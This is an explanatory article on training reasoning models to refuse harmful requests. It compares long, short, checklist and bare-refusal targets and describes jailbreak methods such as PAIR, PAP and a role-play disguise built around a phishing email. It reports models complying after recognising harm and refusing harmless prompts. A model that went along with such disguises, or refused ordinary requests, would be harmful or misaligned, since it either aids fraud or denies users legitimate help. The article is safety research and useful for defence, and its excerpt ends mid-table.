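# Long safety reasoning, short reasoning or plain refusal: what to train a model to write when a request is harmful

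## What are the training targets being compared?

Developers train large language models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, violence or weapons. A common method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs prompts with example responses and trains the model further to reproduce those responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each example response is a target. For a harmful prompt, the target ends in a refusal, but there is disagreement about what, if anything, should come before it.

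The choice hardly arose for chat models, which answer directly. A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called the trace, before it answers. OpenAI released the first large model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek openly released DeepSeek-R1, along with smaller "R1-distilled" models that had learned to reason from R1's output. Most of the experiments on refusal targets use these smaller models. Developers can fine-tune a model on traces as they would on any other text, so they can train it to refuse after a page of deliberation, two sentences, a checklist or no reasoning at all.

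### Why the question arose

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reported that o1, after training to reason over written safety policies before answering, resisted jailbreaks (disguises for harmful requests) better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also declined fewer harmless requests, although making a model more cautious usually makes it decline more of them. OpenAI's explanation was that chat models have to respond at once, without working through borderline cases, and have to infer the safety rules from labelled examples instead of reading them. This suggests that more reasoning should make a model safer, but the comparison cannot show that the safety reasoning was responsible, because o1 differed from the other models in many other ways.

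The open reasoning models that came out soon afterwards proved easy to misuse. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, cite a test by Cisco researchers in which automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 every time. The paper also measures the effect of reasoning training directly, by comparing the chat model Qwen-32B-instruct with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from it. The chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of harmful questions, and the reasoning model to 60.4%. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, found a similar gap in a much smaller model. The chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B responded safely to 92.3% of the prompts in one test set, and its R1-distilled counterpart to 18.2%.

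The ability to reason did not by itself make models safe, so researchers turned to what the reasoning should contain. Academic groups built public datasets of reasoned refusals, including SafeChain and STAR-1, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats as successors to OpenAI's method. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that OpenAI took its example traces from the same model it then trained, whereas several later projects took theirs from a different model. The model that writes the examples is called the teacher model.

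### Where the training signal falls

Fine-tuning lowers a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model gives low probability to the tokens of the target. Write $x$ for the prompt, $r_1,\dots,r_m$ for the tokens of the trace and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the tokens of the answer. The loss for one example is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(r_i \mid x, r_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(a_j \mid x, r, a_{<j}).$$

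The first sum covers the trace and the second covers the answer. In the STAR-1 experiments, the prompt contributes no terms. Each target token counts equally, so when a 380-token trace precedes a 20-token refusal, the trace supplies 95% of the terms. When the trace is empty, nearly all of the training signal comes from the refusal.

Several groups regard it as a defect that a long trace outweighs a short answer in the training loss. Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Thinking*, mention a dataset of questions about images whose traces average 150 times the length of the answers, so the answers supply less than 1% of the terms in the loss. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, raise the same concern about safety classifiers that reason before giving a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", because the verdict is only a word or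 so. Both groups average the loss within each part of the target before adding the parts together, so that a part's length no longer determines its weight. In Perek and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose modestly, from 80.2% to 82.6% in the best of six cases and by about a point or less in the rest. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, instead trained models on the answer tokens alone. Accuracy generally improved, but the models often failed to produce a properly separated trace and answer.

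Counting tokens also overstates how much a model learns from a long trace. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, examined the loss on each token of mathematical traces. After a model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, about three quarters of the tokens had a loss below 0.1, meaning that the model already gave each of them a probability above 90%. Training on such tokens barely changes the model. Most of the learning came from a small share of words where the reasoning changes direction, such as "perhaps", "another" or "wait". If the same is true of refusals, a 400-token trace may not teach much more than a 100-token trace with the same changes of direction. The refusal itself probably teaches little when it follows a trace, since "I'm sorry" is easy to predict after a decision to decline.

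### One request, six targets

Wang and colleagues give a mild example of a harmful request, in which a user asks how to write a deceptive email to steal banking details. A developer could pair this request with any of six training targets.

The simplest target is a bare refusal. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025), which has the broadest comparison of targets, paired every harmful prompt with an empty reasoning trace followed by the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request."

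A fixed-thought refusal puts the same reasoning trace before the refusal for every prompt. Huang and colleagues used "I should not answer this question!", followed by an ordinary refusal. The model therefore learns to write something before it declines, but what it writes doesn't address the specific request.

Short reasoning does address the request. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write it, with instructions to consider possible harm, to keep the reasoning brief and never to refuse without reasoning first. For the bank-details email the trace might run:

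> The user wants an email that tricks people into handing over their bank details. That is phishing, a form of fraud, and the recipients could lose money. I should refuse, but I can offer to explain how to recognise such emails.

Checklist reasoning tests the request against a fixed list of harms. Zhang and colleagues used eight categories, again with GPT-4o as the teacher:

> I'll check this request against each category of unsafe content. It doesn't involve harassment or hate. It does involve illicit activity, because the email is a tool for fraud. It doesn't involve self-harm, sexual content involving minors or graphic violence. It does involve misinformation, because the email would pose as a genuine message, and it violates privacy, because its purpose is to extract account details. The request is harmful, so I must refuse.

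Long safety reasoning comes from a reasoning model with instructions to look for legal and ethical risks. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and the targets averaged about 400 tokens against roughly 150 for short reasoning. The trace has the wandering manner of its teacher:

> Okay, the user is asking for an email that would get people to reveal their banking details. The word "deceptive" doesn't leave much doubt about the purpose. Sending something like this is fraud nearly everywhere, and anyone who falls for it could lose their savings. Maybe the user has an innocent reason, like running security training and needing a sample to show the staff. But they haven't mentioned any training, and a finished email would work just as well on real victims. I shouldn't list the tricks that make these emails convincing either, not even as an outline. So I need to decline clearly. I'll start with "Sorry"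 and say briefly why I can't help.

Without the safety instructions DeepSeek-R1 also produces long traces, and a developer who copies them as they stand trains on unedited distilled traces.

The sixth target is long reasoning with policy citation, in which the trace names or quotes a written rule. Wang and colleagues wrote eight policies, one for each category of harm, showed DeepSeek-R1 those that applied to the request, and told it to cite the relevant passages. The policy text does not appear in the resulting training example, so the model has to learn it from the citations. In place of the general talk of risk, the trace would contain something like this:

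> First, I need to check the policies. This request falls under privacy and personal data. The first rule there is to refuse when a user is trying to get someone's personal information, which certainly includes bank details. A later rule lets me share public information that doesn't identify anyone, but account numbers aren't public. So the policy doesn't allow me to help with this.

GPT-4o sorted the prompts into categories and put this one under privacy, so the cited rule concerns personal data rather than fraud. If a prompt is sorted into the wrong category, the cited rule may not fit the request.

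### Scoring the results

Researchers judge the trained models mainly by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts, plain or disguised, that the model complies with. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if a classifier finds the harmful behaviour in the $i$-th response and 0 if it does not. The classifier is usually a guard model, a model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe; Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are well-known ones. Zhang and colleagues used LlamaGuard3. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard too, but reported the share of safe responses, which is the same measure turned round. The "harmful score" of Huang and colleagues is an attack success rate on undisguised questions, with a different guard model.

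Guard models make mistakes, and Mazeika and colleagues found that many earlier classifiers misjudged simple cases, such as a response that opens with a refusal and then complies anyway. The limit on response length could also shift the rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Small gaps within one paper should also be read with caution. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 questions under each attack, so a single response moves the rate by two points, and a measured rate of 10% has a standard error of about four points.

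Two attacks, PAIR and PAP, recur in this literature. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, using the target model's replies to improve it. PAP rewords the request to make it persuasive. Zhang and colleagues took their training prompts from 200 harmful questions in 20 hand-written disguises. For their models, PAIR and PAP are unseen jailbreaks, meaning disguises that were not in the training data.

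The other number is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines. The prompts usually come from *XSTest* (2023), a collection of safe requests that look like unsafe ones, such as asking how to blow up a balloon. A guard model can't detect needless refusals, because they are safe responses. Wang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to sort the responses into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and counted each partial refusal as half a refusal.

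Attack success rate and over-refusal rate don't mean much without each other. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%. A model that complies with 5% of harmful prompts and declines 8% of harmless ones looks worse on the first measure but is far more useful. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar tradeoff when they left harmless examples out of the training data. Average attack success fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but over-refusal reached 54.7%. With 100 harmless examples mixed in, attack success was between 4.0% and 7.3% and over-refusal was at most 12%.

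### What a fair comparison holds fixed

We can attribute a difference in safety between two models to their training targets only if the rest of their training matched. The most important conditions to match are the harmful prompts, the number of examples, the benign data (harmless prompts with helpful answers), the teacher, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and the base model (where fine-tuning starts). The three main experiments differ on most of these conditions.

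| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets compared | Bare, short, checklist, long | Policy-citing trace, or the same data without it | Fixed-thought, long |
| Harmful prompts | One pool for all targets | Identical | Different for each target |
| Safety examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benign examples | 100 | None | None |
| Source of the traces | DeepSeek-R1 for long, GPT-4o for short and checklist | DeepSeek-R1 | R1-family model for long, a fixed sentence for the other |
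| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Base models | Four reasoning models, 7B to 32B | Three reasoning and three chat models, 1.5B to 8B | Three reasoning models, 32B |

The teacher model is the condition most easily overlooked. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only correct solutions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 29.5% on five mathematics tests after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 50.5% after training on gpt-oss-120b's. The teacher also matters in safety training, though the effect is smaller. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a 7B model, short reasoning gave an average attack success rate of 7.3% with GPT-4o as the teacher and 14.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For long safety reasoning, the rate was 6.7% with DeepSeek-R1 and 14.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the teacher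 doubled the rate, while the main comparison for that model found a gap of only 0.6 points between long and short reasoning. That comparison changes both the teacher and the length, so the change of teacher could obscure a real effect of length in either direction.

Learning rate complicates comparisons between papers. Zhang and colleagues tried rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and got the best results at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The lowest rate left attack success much higher, and the higher rates damaged both safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues trained at ten times Zhang's best rate, so the learning rate, rather than the targets, may explain some of the reasoning loss they report. The base model also matters because it determines how much safety can improve. Before safety training, the R1-distilled models in the STAR-1 study responded safely to 35.8% of prompts at 1.5 billion parameters and to 68.4% at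 32 billion.

Training sets can differ even when they draw on the same pool of prompts. Zhang and colleagues discarded unsafe responses before drawing 1,000 examples for each target, so the remaining prompts may differ between targets. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the reasoning traces from a finished dataset, which kept the prompts, answers and teacher the same. Their design is the cleanest of the three, but it can only show the effect of including a trace, not how long the trace should be.

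## Does a longer trace make a model safer than a short one?

The most direct test found almost no difference in safety between long and short traces. Zhang and colleagues trained the same models on long safety reasoning, short reasoning, checklist reasoning and bare refusals, then attacked them all in the same way. Training on any of the three kinds of reasoning cut the share of attacks that succeeded from well over half to roughly one in twenty. Training on bare refusals worked for only some of the models.

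### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison twice. The first run, published in May 2025, mixed the safety examples with 4,000 mathematics problems solved by DeepSeek-R1. The revised run replaced those problems with 100 harmless XSTest prompts and changed some of the models. The results of the two runs agree on most points.

To make the training prompts, the researchers took 200 harmful questions from HarmBench and applied each of the 20 disguises to every question, which gave 4,000 prompts. For each target, they drew 1,000 safety examples at random from the safe responses to these prompts.

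The instructions to the teacher models differed in more than trace length. The instructions for the long traces also required DeepSeek-R1 to refuse at once if it found a risk, and not to consider other ways of helping even if the request was framed as fiction. GPT-4o's instructions for the short traces had no such warning.

The first run used four models: the R1-distilled versions of Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and s1.1-3B and s1.1-14B, which had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. The revised run used four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the two R1-distilled models and Qwen3-14B. The researchers tested each trained model on 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, a standard collection, in three forms: plain, under PAP, and under PAIR with up to three attempts. They measured over-refusal in the first run on all 250 safe XSTest prompts, and in the revised run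 on the 150 that were not used for training. They measured reasoning on MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems), AIME 2024 (30 competition problems, each attempted four times) and LiveCodeBench (166 programming problems).

The attack success rates below average the three forms of attack and the four models. The reasoning score averages the three benchmarks.

| Target | Length in tokens | Attack success, revised run | Attack success, first run | Over-refusal, first run | Reasoning score, first run |
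|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 58.8% | 70.7% | 1.9% | 51.8 |
| Long safety reasoning | 397 | 5.7% | 4.8% | 13.6% | 51.1 |
| Short reasoning | 155 | 6.8% | 5.5% | 15.7% | 48.4 |
| Checklist reasoning | 176 | 4.2% | 3.7% | 22.0% | 48.6 |
| Bare refusal | 17 | 31.5% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 51.0 |

Long traces were more than twice as long as short ones and reduced attack success by about one more percentage point. Checklist reasoning had the lowest attack success in both runs, but it also made the models refuse harmless prompts most often.

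The averages for reasoning obscure a difference between the two families of models. The R1-distilled models lost at most about a point and a half on any of the four targets. The s1.1 models lost more, especially with the shorter traces: s1.1-14B fell from 51.2 to 48.3 after long safety reasoning, to 44.8 after short reasoning and to 43.4 after checklist reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the R1-distilled models held up better because they had trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, against 1,000 for s1.1. That could explain why the s1.1 models are fragile, but not why short traces hurt them more than long ones. Short traces probably teach a habit of brief thinking that carries over to mathematics. But this doesn't easily account for the result with bare refusals, which contain no thinking at all and lowered s1.1-14B's score by only 1.3 points.

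### Why bare refusals work on one model and fail on another

The average for bare refusals is misleading because it combines one near-total failure with several fair successes. In the first run, attack success before and after training on bare refusals was as follows.

| Model | Plain questions | PAP | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 60% → 14% | 64% → 40% | 66% → 68% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 36% → 2% | 56% → 12% | 76% → 14% |
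| s1.1-3B | 88% → 12% | 72% → 16% | 84% → 10% |
| s1.1-14B | 92% → 6% | 72% → 6% | 82% → 10% |

The 7B model learned to refuse harmful questions asked directly but still had no defence against PAIR, a jailbreak attack. In the revised run, it showed no overall improvement, while the attack success rate for Qwen3-14B was 1.3% (two of 150 responses).

The benign examples help to explain the failure. They all had long traces, while every harmful example had an empty one, so the model learns to decide at the first step whether to close the trace and refuse or to start thinking and help. No example shows a model starting to think, noticing a problem and then declining. The model therefore leaves the trace empty only when it recognises the harm from the prompt. If a disguised request gets past that first judgement, the model thinks much as it did before safety training. The sample outputs in the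 paper fit this account. The trace was empty when the defence held, but when the defence failed, the model planned the harmful content in an ordinary trace.

A simple formula makes the point more precise. Let $q$ be the chance that the model recognises the harm at once, and $h$ the chance that it complies if it starts thinking. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx (1-q)\,h.$$

Training on bare refusals can raise $q$ but gives the model no practice at lowering $h$. Assuming $h$ stays at the untrained attack success rate, the 7B model recognised about 77% of plain questions, 38% of those reworded by PAP and none of those rewritten by PAIR. The same calculation for the 32B model gives 94%, 79% and 82%. These figures are rough, especially for PAIR, which can try more than once, but they suggest that how well training on bare refusals works depends on how well the model could already recognise disguised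 harmful requests. Traces that address the request can also lower $h$, because they contain examples of thinking that ends in a refusal.

A model's size does not determine how well it recognises harm, since s1.1-3B did better than the 7B model. The s1.1 models have had little reasoning training, and the one that Huang and colleagues studied was built from a chat model that refused most harmful questions. They may have kept more of a chat model's ability to recognise what to refuse.

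Qwen3-14B has a different advantage, because it already knew how to answer with an empty trace, as a bare refusal does. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 models can answer with or without thinking, and the training examples for answering without thinking contain an empty trace. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the models with up to 14 billion parameters learned both modes from larger Qwen3 models, and that a developer can turn thinking off by inserting the empty trace in advance. Training on a thousand bare refusals may have taught Qwen3-14B to stop thinking in general as well as to refuse. Its score on LiveCodeBench fell from 63.9 to 25.9, as would be expected if it had begun to answer programming problems without working through them. The revised training set had only 100 examples with long traces to counteract this effect.

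Some of the safety gain may also come from the lack of thinking rather than from better recognition of harm. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that R1-distilled models complied with fewer harmful requests when a cap shortened their traces, although the cap helped less against jailbreaks that adapt to the model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that removing the safety reasoning from the targets for Qwen3-0.6B slightly improved the average safety score but lowered the reasoning scores, a tradeoff like the one in Qwen3-14B.

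Empty traces cannot explain every loss of reasoning skill, because a model can also lose skill after training on long traces. DeepSeek warns that its R1 models sometimes skip thinking by producing an empty trace, and that this can hurt their performance. But in the first run, the 32B model's score on MATH-500 fell from 92.2% to 85.6% after training on long safety reasoning, almost as far as the 85.2% it scored after training on bare refusals. After training on short reasoning, it scored 91.2%.

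### Why a short trace might be enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that short reasoning does so well because judging a request is simpler than solving a mathematics problem, long deliberation gives a model more chances to reason its way to an unsafe answer, and short traces are easier to learn.

The first argument has some merit. A competition problem may take dozens of steps, each depending on the last, and a model that skips one gets the wrong answer. Once it is clear that an email is meant to steal bank details, little remains to work out. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the safety traces are far shorter than the mathematical ones, which average about 2,300 tokens. Even without special instructions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote only about 770 tokens on the harmful prompts. This is weak evidence, however, because DeepSeek-R1 is easy to jailbreak, so how much it writes about a harmful request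 doesn't show how much it should write.

Models trained on unedited distilled traces do show the danger of deliberating too long. In some responses, they repeat or add harmful material while reasoning about the request. But the teacher that wrote the long safety reasoning in the main comparison was instructed not to do this, and models trained on that reasoning were about as safe as those trained on short reasoning, so length alone did no visible harm.

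Zhang and colleagues tested the third argument by training the R1-distilled 7B model and s1.1-3B at three learning rates, for one, three or five passes through the data. Short and checklist reasoning lowered attack success at a low learning rate with few passes, while long safety reasoning needed more training or a higher rate. With too much training, however, short and checklist reasoning led to much more over-refusal. The difference grew when the researchers left out the mathematics problems, with over-refusal climbing quickly for short and checklist reasoning and more slowly for long. A developer who can't tune the settings carefully may therefore have a reason to prefer long traces, even if the best results are the same.

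This also complicates the main comparison. The revised run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, the lowest of the three tried in the first run. At that rate, short targets do well and long ones learn slowly. Each target might have done better at its own best setting, and long safety reasoning would probably have improved the most.

A smaller experiment on the 7B model gives less support to the idea that short traces are easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues cut the safety examples from 1,000 to 400. If long traces were much harder to learn, attack success should have risen most for the model trained on them. It rose from 4.7% to 6.0% for long safety reasoning, from 4.7% to 5.3% for short reasoning and from 4.7% to 6.0% for checklist reasoning. Those are increases of only one or two failures in 150 responses, so 400 examples of any of the three seem to be nearly as good for safety as 1,000. But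 the model trained on long traces scored 80.0% on MATH-500 with 400 examples, against 90.6% with 1,000, while scores for short and checklist reasoning hardly moved. It's hard to see why less safety training would hurt mathematics, and with only one training run the drop could be chance.

### How much weight the differences can bear

The average for each target is based on 600 responses, from 50 questions, three forms of attack and four models. In the revised run, 34 of the 600 responses for long safety reasoning were harmful, compared with 41 for short reasoning and 25 for checklist reasoning. If we treat the responses as independent, the seven-response gap between long and short is compatible with short reasoning being anywhere from about 1.5 percentage points safer to about 4 points less safe. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same 50 questions recur throughout and each model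 was trained only once on each target.

Results for the 32B model without safety training suggest how noisy these measurements are. Its attack success rate under PAIR was 76% in the first run and 64% in the revised one. PAIR uses an attacking model that writes different prompts each time, so a difference of six questions in 50 could be due to chance. That difference is larger than any between the averages for the three targets with reasoning.

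Checklist reasoning did better than short reasoning in both runs, so that result is less likely to be luck. But its lead over long safety reasoning in the first run came entirely from the smallest model, s1.1-3B, which complied with none of the 150 attacks but also declined 36% of the harmless prompts. It had probably become more cautious about everything, rather than better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The other three models gave 22 harmful responses out of 450 with either checklist or long safety reasoning.

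One result weakly favours long traces. Under PAIR, the strongest of the three attacks, short reasoning did worse than long on all four models in the first run, with an average attack success rate of 12% against 7%. The content of the traces seems a more likely explanation than a determined attacker exploiting a brief analysis, because checklist reasoning reached 7.5% with traces less than half as long as the long ones. In the sample failures, a model trained on short reasoning accepted that a dangerous plan was for a film and began working out the details. Only the teacher for the long traces had been told to reject this kind of excuse.

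The teacher's instructions affected compliance even when trace length barely changed. A milder safety prompt, also given to DeepSeek-R1, produced traces of about 435 tokens, slightly longer than the 397 of the main long target. Models trained on these traces complied with 18% of PAIR attacks in the first run, compared with 7% for models trained on the main long target. The main comparison changed the teacher, the instructions and the length together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length.

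The over-refusal rates also have problems. In the revised run, XSTest supplied both the 100 harmless training prompts and the 150 test prompts. The two sets don't overlap, but a model trained on some XSTest prompts will do better on the others than on unfamiliar requests. The first run avoided this problem but cut off every XSTest response after 256 tokens. If that limit covered the trace as well as the answer, a model that writes a 400-token trace would often have hit the limit before refusing, while a model with a short trace would have had room to refuse. The first run may therefore have undercounted needless refusals after long safety reasoning, and the small advantage of long over short reasoning on this measure may not be real.

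Two conclusions hold despite these objections. A trace of about 150 tokens can provide most of the protection of one of about 400 tokens, at least against disguises like PAP and PAIR. Some reasoning is also much better than none for a model that is poor at recognising disguised harm. In the first run, the R1-distilled 7B model complied with 41% of attacks after training on bare refusals and with 5% after training on any of the three targets with reasoning. The experiment does not support a ranking of long, short and checklist reasoning, though one of them could still have a modest advantage.

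### Whether harder attacks need longer reasoning

A tie under PAP and PAIR might not hold against more elaborate disguises. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAPO* that the amount of safety reasoning should grow with the complexity of the attack. One sentence may be enough to reject a plain request for help with a bomb. But they argue that a model is likely to comply with a request hidden in a coding task or a cipher if it writes one sentence about safety and then many about the task.

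They support this with a theorem about a simplified model. A prompt $x_0$ is a blend of one harmful idea $c_0$ and $k$ harmless ones that disguise it:

$$x_0 = \frac{1}{k+1}\left(c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_k\right).$$

The trace contains a series of judgements about these ideas, and each judgement that $c_0$ is harmful pushes the model towards refusing. The strength of the push depends on $c_0$'s share of the prompt, $1/(k+1)$. As the disguise grows, each judgement pushes less, so the model needs more of them to refuse. By the theorem, this number grows at least in proportion to $k$.

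The conclusion depends on assumptions that a real model may not meet. In the theorem, a model has to accumulate many small pushes and cannot separate the harmful idea from its wrapping to judge it alone. A capable model may manage this in one sentence, by noting that a story is a pretext for a recipe. The theorem also counts judgements rather than tokens. Checklist reasoning makes eight judgements in 176 tokens, while a rambling trace may make fewer in 400. The result gives only a rate of growth, so it does not show at what level of complexity a short trace would stop being enough.

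Wei and colleagues also examined the traces of Qwen3-1.7B on jailbreaks sorted into three levels of complexity. From the simplest level to the hardest, attack success rose from 9% to 58%, and the average trace lengthened from 371 to 1,096 tokens. At every level, safety reasoning made up a larger share of the trace when the model refused than when it complied (24.8% versus 6.4% at the hardest level).

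This pattern does not show that more safety reasoning causes refusals. A model that is already going to refuse has little to write about except safety, whereas one that is going to comply will spend its trace on the task. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that later thinking often has limited influence on whether a model refuses, which makes this explanation more plausible. The amount of safety reasoning also follows a different pattern from its share of the trace. Multiplying each share by the average trace length gives about 200 tokens of safety reasoning in refusals at the simplest level, 300 at the middle level and 270 at the hardest. These are only estimates, because the average also covers traces that end in compliance. But they give little sign that successful refusals of the hardest prompts needed more safety reasoning than those of moderately difficult ones.

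The training method that Wei and colleagues propose is a better test than the correlation. It begins with supervised fine-tuning on traces whose safety analysis is longer for more complex prompts. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The general reward, one part of the score, depends on whether the model refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones. The risk-aware reward, the other part, depends on whether the safety analysis suits the difficulty of the prompt. The method does not favour length in itself, because an analysis that is too long scores no higher than one that is too superficial.

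On Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning reduced attack success on WildJailbreak, a large set of disguised requests, from 70.9% to 36.1%, and the full method reduced it to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues also tried each reward alone. Attack success was 34.4% with only the risk-aware reward, barely lower than after fine-tuning, and 22.3% with only the general reward. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding the right decision. Adding the risk-aware reward to the general one reduced attack success by a further 6.5 points. This is the best evidence here that matching the analysis to the attack helps. But the risk-aware reward is also higher for analyses that uncover the hidden risk, and the experiment didn't include a model trained to write equally perceptive analyses at a fixed short length.

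## Why do unedited traces from a strong reasoning model teach little safety?

Zhang and colleagues also trained their models on unedited traces that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without safety instructions. They used the prompts from the main comparison and removed unsafe responses with ReasoningShield, a guard model that reads traces as well as answers. In the revised run, this training lowered the four models' average compliance with PAIR attacks only from 76% to 63%. Training on traces that the same teacher wrote under strict instructions, and that passed the same filter, lowered it to 13%.

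The unedited traces did teach the models to refuse plain questions, on which average attack success fell from 36.5% to 10.5%. Under PAP it fell only from 64% to 49%. Qwen3-14B already refused nearly all plain questions, so it had little to gain on them, and its attack success rate under PAIR barely moved, from 92% to 90%. The models learned mainly to refuse undisguised requests, which is odd because they were trained on 1,000 examples of safe responses to disguised requests and no undisguised harmful prompts.

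### Five risky patterns

Zhang and colleagues read the unedited traces and found five patterns that might explain the failure. They then had OpenAI's o3 model label the traces. To illustrate the patterns, suppose a user asks the model to play Slick, a con artist in a comedy, who teaches an apprentice to write an email for stealing bank details.

In some traces there is no recognition of harm, and the request is only a writing task:

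> The scene needs a confident con artist and a nervous apprentice. Slick should explain each part of the email as he writes it, with a joke every few lines.

Such a trace counts as risky even if the answer turns out to be a refusal, because nothing in the reasoning leads to one.

In strong vacillation, the trace recognises the harm but weighs up whether to provide the harmful content anyway:

> This email could be used for real fraud. But it's only a comedy, and the scene won't work unless the email is convincing. Maybe I could write it and add a warning at the end.

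Weak vacillation is milder. The trace rules out the harmful content, then looks for a way to go along with the rest of the prompt, such as its persona, story or output format:

> I can't write a working phishing email. But I can stay in character. Slick could brag about his career and then refuse to share his secrets.

A trace can also contain harmful additions, which are details that would help someone carry out the request:

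> The email would have to get past spam filters, and the usual ways to do that are [two techniques]. Explaining them would be irresponsible, so I'll decline.

Finally, the answer can contradict the trace. The trace might end with "This is fraud whatever the setting, so I should refuse", but the model then answers as Slick and gives the lesson. The label also covers the reverse case, where the model treats the request as acceptable in the trace but declines it in the answer without giving a reason.

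It seems fairly rare for a safe trace to lead to an unsafe answer. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used Llama Guard to judge the traces and answers of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models separately. On StrongREJECT, a collection of about 310 harmful prompts, 1.7% of responses had a safe trace and an unsafe answer, while 22.4% had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. A developer who filters responses by their answers alone would therefore keep many traces with harmful content.

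### The pattern that a safety filter misses

ReasoningShield does check the traces, and it removed most examples of the other patterns, but the share of traces with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. A response in which Slick brags but reveals nothing is harmless, so it passes the filter. If nearly all such responses pass while the filter discards half of the total, their share doubles.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether weak vacillation was responsible by training the R1-distilled 7B model on different sets of 250 examples. A set without the other patterns did no better than the filtered data. When they removed weak vacillation as well, attack success fell from 45% to 21%.

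The drop is large, and it is the best evidence that a harmless-looking habit in the training data can make a model unsafe. The other four patterns may also do damage. Removing them probably raised the share of weak vacillation above 66%, and the harm from that increase could have cancelled out any benefit. The sets may also differ in their prompts. Weak vacillation can arise only when a disguise asks for something besides the harmful content, so removing it also removes many role-play prompts. But that should make the model more vulnerable to role-play attacks, so it is unlikely to explain why the model became safer.

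Zhang and colleagues argue that these examples encourage partial compliance, which makes full compliance more likely. A small model can readily learn to take on a persona, but staying in character for a whole page without revealing anything useful is probably harder. DeepSeek-R1 is much more capable than a 7B model, so the smaller model may copy the persona without learning to withhold useful information.

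Better filtering would discard most of the data, because only 6.6% of the unedited responses, or about 260 of the 4,000, were free of all five patterns. Changing what the teacher writes is more efficient.

### Two sets of instructions for the teacher

The first set of instructions comes from *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had noticed that DeepSeek-R1 often pointed out the risks of a request in its trace and then complied. When a user wanted to hide a large event from the police, for example, the model raised the legal problems in its trace, settled on general advice with a reminder about the law, and then gave an answer full of practical tips. The researchers concluded that the model could recognise harm but had not clearly learned how to respond to it, so they told it to refuse whenever it found an obvious risk. Giving it detailed safety policies had worked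 less well, because it sometimes argued that a request belonged in a less restricted category.

Zhang and colleagues used this RealSafe prompt unchanged, then wrote an "Improved" prompt to target the patterns it did not address. The Improved prompt produced the long safety reasoning in the main comparison.

| Matter | RealSafe prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Try to answer the query | Assess the risks |
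| When to refuse | The risk is very apparent and clearly breaks rules or laws | The request breaks rules or policies |
| How to refuse | Decide while thinking, then refuse clearly | Refuse at once, in both trace and answer |
| Harmful details | Not mentioned | Never give any, even in the trace |
| Fiction and hypotheticals | Not mentioned | Refuse all the same, without looking for another way to help |
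| Further instructions in a harmful prompt | Not mentioned | Do not follow them |
| Match between trace and answer | Not mentioned | Start the answer with "Sorry" if the trace calls for refusal |
| No clear risk | Follow the user's demand | Fulfil the request |

Both prompts address the failure to recognise harm, but only the Improved prompt also addresses harmful additions, contradictory answers and the two kinds of vacillation. The results below are averages over the four models in the revised run.

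| Training data | Trace and answer, in tokens | Plain questions | PAP | PAIR | Over-refusal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 36.5% | 64.0% | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8 |
| Unedited traces | 566 | 10.5% | 49.0% | 63.0% | 1.9% | 64.0 |
| RealSafe prompt | 435 | 1.5% | 7.0% | 26.0% | 5.5% | 65.1 |
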